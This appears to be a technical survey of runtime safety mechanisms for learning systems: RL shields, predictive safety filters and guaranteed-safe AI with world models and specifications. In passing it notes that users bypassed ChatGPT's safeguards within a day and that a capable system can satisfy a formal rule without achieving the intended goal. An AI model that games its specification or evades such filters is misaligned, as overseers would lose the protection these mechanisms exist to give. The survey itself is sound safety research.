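In the top right-hand cell, the robot and the cart are as far apart as the corridor allows, and a proximity sensor would detect nothing, but the robot is still unsafe. If it heads for the alcove, the cart can reach square 4 when the robot reaches square 2, and from there the cart can always catch it. If the robot waits, the cart only gets closer. The positions that are never marked form the safe set.

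The shield also keeps the robot from moving left out of square 3 while the cart is in square 5. While the cart stayed there, a robot with a parcel for square 1 would never deliver it, no matter how long the cart had stood still.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the learner and replaces its choice only if that choice is unsafe. It also works with a finished controller that has no information about the shield. The learner can make the correction less arbitrary by submitting a ranking of several actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

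Both versions are meant to satisfy minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action would create a chance of breaking the rule, and no later behaviour could remove that chance. The corridor shield meets this condition even though it stops the parcel, because the abstraction allows the cart to roll. Whether a shield has to block an action therefore depends on the model, and a vaguer model gives a shield that blocks more.

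When a shield replaces a learner's unsafe action, the designers can either punish the learner for the action it proposed or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. With the second method, the learner may come to prefer unsafe actions because it has been rewarded for proposing them. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that neither method guarantees a safe learner, so the shield has to stay on after training.

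They tried shields on four kinds of task, all simulated:

- In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid another moving agent. The program computed the shields in 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded learners ever received negative rewards.
- A car learned to drive round a block. Its shield received only one kind of information, which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
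- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The learner scored about as well as before and broke neither rule.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The lack of violations was expected, because the shields guarantee it wherever the abstraction is correct, and in the grids the abstraction was exact. The faster learning is more informative because it suggests that a shield need not reduce performance, at least when the unsafe actions would not have increased reward. In the larger grid, though, only the learner that submitted three ranked actions and received no punishments found the shortest route.

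### When some risk is unavoidable

A robot among people can seldom reduce its risk to zero, and a shield that allows only risk-free actions may block nearly everything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore models the environment's responses with a Markov decision process, which specifies how likely each next state is after each action.

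For every action *a* in a state *s*, their program computes a number that we can call *r*(*s*, *a*): the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching danger after taking *a*, if the system acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if

*δ* · *r*(*s*, *a*) ≤ the smallest *r* of any action available in *s*,

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At *δ* = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at *δ* = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At *δ* = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the best one.

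Suppose the cart in the corridor has a one in ten chance of rolling each turn. The robot is in square 1 and the cart is in square 5, a position the earlier shield counted as lost. If the robot goes right, it gets hit only if the cart rolls on both of the next two turns, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If it waits one turn and then runs, the risk is 2.8 per cent. The limit is 2 per cent with *δ* = 0.5, so the robot has to go now, but 3.3 per cent with *δ* = 0.3, so it may wait.

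Because the rule compares each action with the best one available, the robot always has at least one permitted move. But the comparison also means that the shield allows a 1 per cent risk in one square and forbids the same risk in the next. From square 2, moving right carries no risk, so any *δ* above zero forbids standing still, which carries a risk of 1 per cent.

Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game *Pac-Man* and on service robots in a warehouse. They estimated how the ghosts and the other robots move by watching them in smaller layouts. The shielded learners broke the safety rule less often, scored better and needed far fewer practice games than the unshielded ones.

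### Why small risks add up

A designer might prefer a fixed limit, such as 1 per cent per decision, but this does not keep the risk over a whole trip to 1 per cent. Suppose the robot is back in square 2, the cart is in square 5, and the robot's controller tends to stand still. The risk of standing still for one turn is exactly 1 per cent, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the cart rolls to square 4 and then a 10 per cent chance that it hits the robot on the way to the alcove. The shield allows this, and allows it again on the next turn if the cart has not moved. But the cart is certain to roll sooner or later, so a robot that waits until it does has a 10 per cent chance of a collision. The shield misses this because it calculates each risk as if the robot will behave perfectly from the next turn onwards, when in fact the robot keeps standing still.

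*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in general. In one example, a system makes two decisions and then faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of disaster. At each decision it can take a safe option or one that adds an immediate 10 per cent chance of disaster. Taking one risky option brings the total risk to 19 per cent, and taking two brings it to 27.1 per cent. If the overall limit is 20 per cent, the second risky option is acceptable only if the system declined the first. A shield that considers only the current state cannot take the first decision into account, and with *δ* = 0.5 the threshold rule allows both risky options.

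Remembering the past does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the system is equally likely to end up in room A or room B, each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. If the system proposes the fatal action in room A, the right decision for the shield depends on what the system would have done in room B, which a record of the past does not show. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. The original shields do both when the limit is zero, so the difficulty comes from tolerating some risk.

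Their practical answer is to give up some freedom but keep the guarantee. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through logs of the actions the system has tried. They add each one to the permitted set only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the overall limit. The order matters, because permitting risky actions in room A uses up the allowance for room B. They can also extend the shield between runs as new data arrive, but doing so during a run can break the guarantee.

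They compared these shields with older ones on simulated drone deliveries, a slippery corridor with a pit, and a power-management task. In one delivery task, a drone trained only for reward had a 24 per cent chance of crashing. With the crash risk limited to 20 per cent, the zero-risk shield allowed 21 per cent of the drone's choices, while the shield built from logs allowed 66 per cent and brought the risk to exactly 20 per cent. One version of the threshold shield, which allows actions up to a fixed amount riskier than the safest one, blocked nothing and left the risk at 24 per cent. In the power-management task, the same kind of shield left a 48 per cent risk when the limit was 1 per cent. However, for a cautious drone already well under the limit, the guaranteed shields blocked some actions that the threshold shield rightly allowed.

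Other designs include a risk allowance in the system's state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a "safety level" to each state, and *ProSh* (2025) attaches a budget for expected future harm. *ProSh* can work without a known model, but its guarantees are then approximate. *RECREG* (2026) instead fixes a separate budget for each step and proves that the total risk stays within the limit if the budgets add up to no more than that limit. For example, budgets of 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent, 0.125 per cent and so on never exceed 1 per cent in total, but later steps are soon allowed almost no risk.

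*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The system estimates a range for each probability while it learns. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. But a system that never tries the action may never collect the data that would show the action is safe.

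### Too many states

The corridor's states could fit in a table because it had only two moving things and a few squares. On a floor of 20 by 20 squares, a robot can be in 400 places. A robot and a person together have 160,000 possible arrangements, and a second person raises the number to 64 million, without counting speed or heading. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion, and it is the main reason shields have mostly protected agents in small simulated worlds.

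One remedy is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. In *Pac-Man*, a full model must record which pellets remain, and each pellet doubles the number of states. The shield needs only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. Jansen and colleagues report that their safety models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. Even so, computing a shield with a horizon of ten steps took about six hours.

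Another remedy is to compute only what the system is about to need. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. Their shield uses that time to model the situations the robot might face at the next junction, including every route other agents might take meanwhile, and to calculate how risky each turn would be over a fixed number of steps.

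They tested the method on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, where each snake tries to eat its own apples first and must avoid hitting the other. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. At 20 steps, the worst case took about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. The method therefore suits a robot that can wait at the junction if the answer is late. Unlike the original shields, it looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so a snake can still enter a position where every continuation is dangerous if the danger lies beyond that limit.

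The *Snake* experiments also tested the earlier warning about leaving the shield on. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents for 270,000 steps with a reward that encouraged risky attacks, then had each play 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 1% | 698 | 906 |
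| Same shield, plus a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

With the shield on, agents performed about equally well however they had trained. Without it, the agents that had trained under a shield did worst and collided more often. They had never experienced a crash, so they had learned little about avoiding one. Penalizing blocked actions closed only part of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties come too early, several moves before the crash the agent should learn to avoid. A system trained behind a shield may be more dangerous once the shield is removed than a system that never had one.

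### Rules that change on the way

The shields described so far use a rule that is fixed before the robot starts. But a robot exploring an unfamiliar building keeps finding new obstacles, and each one adds a place it must not enter. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) divides the area that the robot can see into cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. With 400 cells there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, far too many to prepare for individually. So the method computes 400 simple shields, one for each cell, and combines the relevant ones when the robot sees which cells contain obstacles.

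To combine shields, the program first keeps only the actions that every relevant shield allows. The robot may then reach a place where one shield allows only a left turn and another allows only a right turn, so no action is left. The program therefore removes actions that lead to such dead ends, and repeats this for any new dead ends the removals create, as in the corridor. This is faster than starting from scratch because the simple shields have already ruled out many actions.

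To account for unseen obstacles, the shield treats everything beyond the robot's view as solid and permits only moves after which the robot can stay within the visible area forever. If the robot moves and the new view leaves no safe plan, the robot keeps using the previous shield until a new one works. This guarantees safety as long as the obstacles stand still, so the guarantee would not cover the person walking towards the hole.

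Corsi and colleagues ran 70 randomly generated navigation tasks with a simulated vehicle. Preparing the simple shields took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. But each simulated step lasts a tenth of a second, so a real vehicle at that speed would often have to wait for its shield. The robot also sometimes got stuck, which a shield allows unless standing still breaks the rule.

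### What an abstraction hides

A model can simplify the world by lumping situations together or by leaving possibilities out, and the two have opposite effects. Corsi and colleagues lump together all positions within a grid cell. They forbid the whole cell if an obstacle touches any part of it, and for each cell they include every place the robot could end up from any position inside. The shield stays safe but may block a gap that the robot could have driven through, or find no safe plan where one exists. A finer grid reduces these false refusals but adds more states.

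If the abstraction leaves out something the environment can do, the shield can miss hazards. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won from the moment the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the proof does not cover such events. Suppose the cart in the corridor can roll two squares in one turn, but the abstraction omits this. The shield's only instruction to the robot in square 2 is to go right, which may take it into the cart's path.

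## Predictive safety filters: acting only while a way out remains

When the task controller proposes an action, a predictive safety filter searches for one escape plan that would still be available afterwards, and allows the action if it finds one. The filter therefore doesn't need to work out in advance which actions are safe in every state, as a shield's designer does. That soon becomes impractical for a vehicle whose position and speed vary continuously.

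Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced the design for systems with linear equations of motion in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018). They extended it to nonlinear systems in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), where they compare the filter to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. The filter only has to keep the car safe, which is generally easier than driving well.

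### The search for a way out

The filter borrows its method from model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from fresh measurements. At time step *k* it solves this problem:

```
minimise     ‖u_p − u_0‖

subject to   x_0 = x(k)
             x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i)      for i = 0, 1, …, N−1
             x_i in X  and  u_i in U    for i = 0, 1, …, N−1
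             x_N in S
```

Suppose a robot is driving straight at the hole at 1 metre per second, with no room to swerve. Its brakes can slow it at 0.5 metres per second squared, half the rate in the earlier braking example. The filter runs every half second.

| Symbol | Meaning | For this robot |
|---|---|---|
| *x*(*k*) | The measured state now | Its distance from the edge and its speed |
| *u_p* | The input the task controller proposes | Keep going at 1 m/s |
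| *x_i*, *u_i* | The planned state and input *i* steps from now | Where it would be, and how hard it would be braking |
| *f* | The world model, which gives the next state | The equations of motion |
| *X* | The states that break no rule | Anywhere outside the hole |
| *U* | The inputs the machine can deliver | Speeding up or braking by at most 0.5 m/s² |
| *N* | The horizon, in steps | Five steps, or 2.5 seconds |
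| *S* | The terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system safe from then on | Standing still outside the hole |

The filter picks the valid plan whose first input is closest to the proposed input. If a valid plan begins with the proposed input itself, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, it applies the closest input that leaves a way out.

The robot needs 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 metre to stop, or 1.5 metres if it first continues for half a second. At 2.2 metres from the edge, the filter lets it drive on, because it could still brake half a second later and stop with 70 centimetres to spare. At 1.7 metres the filter lets it drive on again, with 20 centimetres to spare. At 1.2 metres, another half second at full speed would leave only 70 centimetres, less than the 1 metre it needs to stop. The closest acceptable input is to brake at about 0.29 m/s² for the next half second, after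 which full braking will just stop the robot at the edge.

The filter also stores each plan it finds. If it had found no plan at 1.2 metres, it would have followed the one from the previous step, which was to brake fully from there and stop 20 centimetres short of the hole.

If the horizon is too short, a consequence engine can miss the hole, whereas this filter refuses too many actions. It accepts only plans whose final state is in *S*, and driving on for one step and then braking to a halt takes five steps. With a horizon of four, the filter would make the robot brake even in an empty hall, and the robot could never hold a speed above 0.75 metres per second.

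The optimiser can choose a different input at every step, whereas the 2014 consequence engine simulated one fixed action at a time. If the robot had room to steer, the optimiser could find a swerve that no engineer had specified.

### Why one safe plan leads to the next

At 1.7 metres, the robot's plan is to drive on, brake for four steps, and end at a standstill. Once it has driven on for half a second, four braking steps remain. Adding "stand still" to the end gives a new five-step plan that starts from the robot's new position and breaks no rule. The filter can use this plan if it finds none closer to the task controller's command.

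Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) give the general argument in *Predictive control barrier functions*. At step *k*, the filter finds the inputs *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*_(*N*−1) and applies *u*₀. If the model is right, the system arrives at the planned state *x*₁. The remaining inputs lead to *x_N*, which lies in *S*, and by the definition of *S* some input *ũ* keeps the system there. So *u*₁, …, *u*_(*N*−1), *ũ* is a valid plan at step *k* + 1. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a filter that can find a plan at the start can always find another. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

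The two 2018 designs can use a weaker condition on *S*. They require a controller that keeps the system safe once it reaches *S*, even if the system later leaves *S*. The filter may then fail to find a new full-length plan, in which case it follows the rest of the old plan and hands over to the controller for *S* at the end. In the linear version, *S* can also grow as the system runs, by adding states from which the filter has already found an escape. In a simulation of a weight on a spring, *S* started as a small region and covered a large part of the possible states after 115 steps.

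This guarantee only covers staying within limits, so a robot could still swing back and forth inside them forever. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) therefore add a penalty for being away from a target and require every plan to keep that penalty below a bound that falls over time. A driver-assistance system built this way has to keep the car on the road and also bring it back towards its lane.

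### Buying a guarantee with space

Now suppose the floor is sometimes slippery, so the brakes may deliver only 0.4 m/s². A filter that assumed 0.5 m/s² would let the robot keep driving when it is 1.5 metres from the edge, and on a slippery floor the robot would reach the edge at 0.45 m/s.

If the filter plans for braking at 0.4 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 1²/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25 metres, or 1.75 metres after another half second of driving. The filter now steps in 25 centimetres sooner, even on dry floors where the robot could have used that space safely. The guarantee fails if the brakes are weaker than planned. If worn brakes deliver only 0.3 m/s², a robot that drives for another half second from 1.75 metres away and then brakes will reach the edge at half a metre per second.

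Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter uses a more general version of this margin. It plans with its best estimate of the model but tightens the limits as the plan goes on. At step *i*, each limit shrinks by the fraction

*ε_i* = *ε* (1 − √*ρ*^*i*) / (1 − √*ρ*).

The designer chooses *ε*, the amount of tightening at the first step. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller can bring the system back to its planned path, with lower values meaning faster correction. The tightening increases at later steps because errors have had longer to build up.

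They tried this on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. Its escape was to fall back and hang near the bottom. With settings of *ε* = 0.02 and *ρ* = 0.99, the limits are 2 per cent tighter at the first step and about 38 per cent tighter by the twentieth and last. A 58-step plan would have no room left at the same settings, so a longer horizon is not always better. With the filter, the learner managed the swing in eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit, whereas the same learning policy broke the limits without it. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

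Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any tightening the designer chooses, there is some bound on model error below which the filter keeps the system safe at all future times with a chosen probability. The theorem doesn't give a value for that bound. They suggest finding one by simulating many random starting points and models, and lowering the permitted error until no simulation breaks a limit, so in practice the guarantee depends partly on sampling. They also chose the pendulum's tightening by random simulation.

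The model may be learned from data, so it may be accurate only in the situations the data covers. The filter therefore also rejects plans that pass through states where the model's estimated error is too large. As more data comes in, the estimated error shrinks and the filter can accept more plans.

### Filters with a ready-made escape

Solving an optimisation problem several times a second can be difficult, so other designs start with an escape that an engineer has already written, such as braking to a stop. Kim and colleagues compare three such designs.

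*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding. At each update, the shield simulates the task controller for one interval, followed by the backup policy. If the simulated motion breaks no rule and ends in the terminal safe set, the task controller keeps running until the next update. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. For the robot 1.2 metres from the hole, this means full braking at once instead of the gentler braking the optimiser found.

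A backup control barrier function also simulates the backup policy, but uses the result to adjust the proposed input. It measures the smallest safety margin *h* that the system would have if it started its backup manoeuvre now, then limits how quickly that margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*).

The designer chooses the function *α*, which is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. For the braking robot, *h* is the distance left between the edge and the point where it would stop. If the designer lets this distance shrink no faster than its current length per second, the robot starts slowing 2 metres from the hole, half a metre earlier than with the predictive filter. A poor backup policy makes the resulting safe set small, but Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, found that a good one makes it nearly as large as possible in many practical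 problems.

Both designs are prone to the false refusals described earlier, because they judge a proposed action only by whether the backup manoeuvre would still work after it. Suppose a robot is 1.4 metres from the hole and heading towards it at 1 metre per second, and its controller will turn left into a clear aisle after another metre. Model predictive shielding checks whether the robot could drive on for half a second and then brake in time. That would take 1.5 metres, so the shield stops the robot, even though it would have turned before reaching the hole.

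The third design, gatekeeper, reduces this problem by also choosing when to switch. It looks for the longest time the task controller can run with the backup policy still able to take over safely. Here it could find that in two seconds the robot will be in the aisle with room to stop, and let it continue. Gatekeeper accepts every proposal that model predictive shielding accepts, because the options it tries include switching after one interval. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for backup barrier functions, except at the boundary of the region where that filter leaves the controller's actions unchanged.

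They tested all three in simulation. In one task, a robot had to get along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket in the wall. In the other task, a car drove down a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and its backup policy was to move to an empty lane further over. These are averages over five trials:

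| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: controller left alone | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Hallway: computing time | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |
| Motorway: controller left alone | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot went into the pocket once, waited for the obstacle to pass, and then drove to the goal. On the motorway, the other filters made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear.

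One of the reviewers, Dimitra Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper, and the two scenes suit it well because in both, a backup that would fail now becomes possible later. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if it searches too short a period or tries too few switching times.

The extra freedom also reduces safety. For the last 60 centimetres before its turn, the robot in the example is too close to the hole to brake in time, so it depends on the controller turning left as simulated and on the aisle staying clear. A filter that requires an escape after every interval does not have to predict what the controller will do in two seconds, which matters if the controller is a person.

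### A model car and a deliberately bad driver

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested the optimising version on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car, on a track 80 centimetres wide. The filter ran on a laptop 80 times a second and planned 60 steps ahead, or three-quarters of a second. A motion-capture system tracked the car, and the model included the way tyres lose grip in hard cornering.

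The car's escape was to reach a terminal safe set rather than to stop. This set consisted of states close to driving along the centre line at a constant speed, from which a simple controller could keep the car on the track. Tearle and colleagues calculated the set for bends of different sharpness. They then searched from 1,000 random starting points for states from which the car would leave the set, and found none.

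In one experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick. At first the driver steered sensibly and the filter passed the commands on almost unchanged. Then the driver deliberately failed to turn into corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected both the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track for the whole lap.

In another, a neural network learned to drive by imitating an expert controller. In each round, the network drove the real car, the expert computed the action it would have taken in each state the car reached, and the network trained again with these examples added. In the first round, the network tried to cut corners and the filter often had to intervene. A few rounds later, the network drove close to the expert's line with almost no major interventions. The agents trained behind a shield in *Snake* had not learned to avoid crashes, but this network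 had an expert to show it the right action in each state it reached. Tearle and colleagues show the interventions as colours on a map of the track and give no counts, so it is hard to say how much the network improved.

The guarantee did not strictly apply to this car. Tearle and colleagues allowed plans to break the track limits and the terminal condition, with a penalty, so that the optimiser would always return an answer. Their safe set was also valid only while the bend stayed equally sharp, not where one bend joined another. They considered this good enough in practice, and the car's behaviour supports that judgement. The experiment is evidence of good engineering, but it does not test the theorem.

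A filter that works in theory can still be unpleasant to drive with. Tearle and colleagues added a penalty for sudden changes in the controls. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned filter based on a barrier function with 83 people in a full-scale racing simulator. A filter that takes over at the last possible moment can startle the driver, so this one made smaller corrections and blended them with the driver's own commands. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction than with a last-moment filter, and the new filter was at least as good at preventing failures.

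### What has to be true

The proof assumes that the filter has already found a plan in the starting state. It also assumes that, from then on, the bound on model error is correct, the safe set is valid and the optimiser returns a solution in time.

The safe set can be hard to find because standing still is not always safe. A stationary robot may get hit in the corridor with the rolling cart, and a robot that stops beside a person walking towards a hole may let them fall in. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a 2026 paper, points out that a robot moving through unknown and changing surroundings has to construct a valid safe set as it goes.

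The racing car had a time limit of 12.5 milliseconds per step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the optimisation problem is a quadratic program, a well-understood type, if the motion is linear and the limits have flat sides. Nonlinear motion makes it much harder. Agrawal and Panagou (2025) warn in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* that an optimiser for nonlinear motion can be slow or fail without warning. A stored plan protects the robot if the software notices the failure, but not if the optimiser returns a faulty plan that nothing checks. Simulating a fixed backup policy avoids this risk, which is the main argument for the simpler designs.

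An error larger than the bound can leave the filter with no valid plan. Suppose someone shoves the robot forward, so that it is 80 centimetres from the hole and moving at 1 metre per second. Wabersich and Zeilinger propose a recovery method for such cases. A second calculation finds the smallest violation of the limits that would make a plan possible, and the filter then chooses the input within those relaxed limits that is closest to the proposed one. They prove that, under certain conditions, the violation shrinks over time until the original filter works again. This suits a car that has drifted slightly over a lane marking, but the robot needs a metre to stop, so it will go over the edge however the filter relaxes its limits.

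## Guaranteed-safe AI: a world model, a specification and a proof

The shields and filters described so far protect machines whose motion can be described by a table or a few equations. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than the people who check them. They argue that testing alone cannot provide these guarantees, because it covers only the situations somebody thought to try. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as a field that did better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

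### The definition

In the formal version of their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system has four parts:

- A policy *π* takes everything the system has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A safety specification *ψ* assigns the policy and the world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody gets hurt.
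- A verifier *V* calculates or estimates that number, and may return a range.

The system qualifies if *V*(*π*, *m*) falls within a permitted range. Suppose the limit for a delivery robot is a 1 per cent chance of hurting somebody per trip. If the verifier shows that the chance is between 0 and 0.3 per cent, the robot may make the trip. If it can only show that the chance is between 0 and 2 per cent, the robot must stay put, even if the true figure is 0.1 per cent.

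Under the definition, the limit should reflect risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should include too many possible effects rather than too few. The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet. For the robot near the hole, the model must include the wet patch on the floor and the second pedestrian who is about to come through the door.

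Engineers can verify the whole policy before use or verify each output as it is produced. Shields and predictive filters check individual actions, so they resemble small-scale versions of guaranteed-safe AI.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
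| 0 | None; the assumptions are buried in the training data and the code | A robot that has learned purely by trial and error |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A video model that predicts the next few seconds of camera footage |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models scientists have proposed | An AI that weighs many theories of how pedestrians move |
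| 3 | Probabilistic cause-and-effect models that experts have audited in full | Braking equations with measured probabilities for floor grip |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | Braking equations proved to cover everything physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A program that never outputs a certain command, whatever its input |

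A learned video model belongs at Level 1. It may predict what happens in a busy corridor better than any hand-written simulator, but if it predicts solid floor where there is a hole, no engineer can find the faulty assumption by reading the model. Learned models also tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations.

Simulators written by hand are harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put manually built models at Level 4 or 5 and mention those used for aircraft and self-driving cars. That seems too high for Stage, the simulator in Winfield's consequence engine. People can read all of its code, which partly meets Level 3, but it predicts a single future without probabilities, and nobody has proved that it covers everything that could happen on a real floor.

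At the levels in between, AI helps write the model. A language model could turn scientific knowledge into probabilistic programs that people can read. This would reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs. Yoshua Bengio's proposal to estimate harm across many candidate theories starts at Level 2. One system can also mix levels, modelling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely.

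### Leaving out detail without leaving out danger

Level 4 relies on sound abstraction, which leaves out detail but still allows for everything the real system can do. The grid cells that Corsi and colleagues used for their shields do the same.

Suppose a model records only which half-metre strip of floor the robot is in, counting back from the edge of the hole. The robot is in the strip between 1 and 1.5 metres away, and in one time step it rolls forward by 0.4 to 0.6 metres. It could end up anywhere between 0.4 and 1.1 metres from the edge, so a sound model has to list three possible strips. A model that listed only the middle one would usually be right but unsound, because a robot that starts 1 metre away and rolls 0.6 metres ends up in the strip next to the hole.

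Dalrymple and colleagues write the condition as

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*.

Here *f* is how the real system moves, *a* translates a real state into the model's terms, and *g* is how the model moves. The left side applies the robot's real movement and then finds its strip. The right side finds the robot's strip first and then uses the model to predict the next one. Every result on the left must also appear on the right, but the right may contain extra results that never occur.

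A sound model can therefore be vague. For example, the prediction "the robot will be less than 1.5 metres from the edge" is true but nearly useless. A more precise prediction may be more useful, but it may also be false. A guarantee requires above all that the model be true, but the model must also be precise enough to permit some action.

A world model that starts from physics also needs facts that no proof about physics can supply. For example, whether a molecule poisons people depends on what human cells contain, which researchers have to learn by observation.

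### Covering people without predicting them

Suppose workshop measurements show that a robot's brakes fail once in every 1,000 stops. The uncertainty about brake failure is Bayesian, because we can estimate its probability from the measurements. There is also uncertainty about whether the person beside the hole will step into the robot's path. That uncertainty is Knightian if nobody has data on how people like her behave in places like this.

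A world model can handle both at once by listing the things she might do, without probabilities, and attaching the brakes' probabilities to each. If she stays put, the chance of a collision is zero. If she steps out while the robot still has room to stop, it hits her only if the brakes fail, so the chance is 0.1 per cent. The verifier takes the worst case and reports a bound of 0.1 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the robot may go, and nobody has had to estimate how likely she is to step out. Once the robot is too close to stop, a collision is certain in the worst case, so the verifier rejects the action.

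This is why the definition has the world model return a set of distributions. Computer scientists call the part without probabilities nondeterminism. If somebody knew that she steps out 3 per cent of the time, the calculated risk would fall to 0.003 per cent, but the higher figure can be calculated without knowing how often she steps out.

The alternative to listing what people might do would be a model that predicted them accurately, which Dalrymple and colleagues think would amount to a human-level AI. Listing possibilities works well for physical movements, since physiology limits how far anyone can step in half a second. It is less clear what the list would include for a person reading a chatbot's advice.

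### Eight levels of specification

The scale for safety specifications also runs from nothing to the unattainable:

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | A panel watches the robot and says whether it looks safe |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language that an uninspectable AI interprets | "Don't hurt anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Nobody enters the hole |
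| 4 | A logical formula with learned parts inside it | The robot never touches a person, and a neural network decides what counts as a person |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles, with every part audited by people | An AI-drafted safety code for a warehouse |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for broad properties | The robot never causes harm, with "harm" defined mathematically |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in every situation | |

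The shields' temporal-logic rules are at Level 3, and Winfield's scale of danger is roughly there too. Such rules work as long as the property they describe stays close to what people care about, but a capable system can satisfy the rule without achieving what people care about. "The person is not in the hole" is true if the robot catches her arm, but also if it knocks her unconscious two metres from the edge. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be very accurate when the system is good at planning.

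They also suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit pedestrians" is much easier to state.

### A self-driving car, from road tests to proofs

The car is one of their worked examples. Its specification is a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule can have its own form, such as a temporal-logic formula or a limit on a probability. A rule against hitting people might rank above a rule about staying in lane, so the car may leave its lane to avoid a cyclist.

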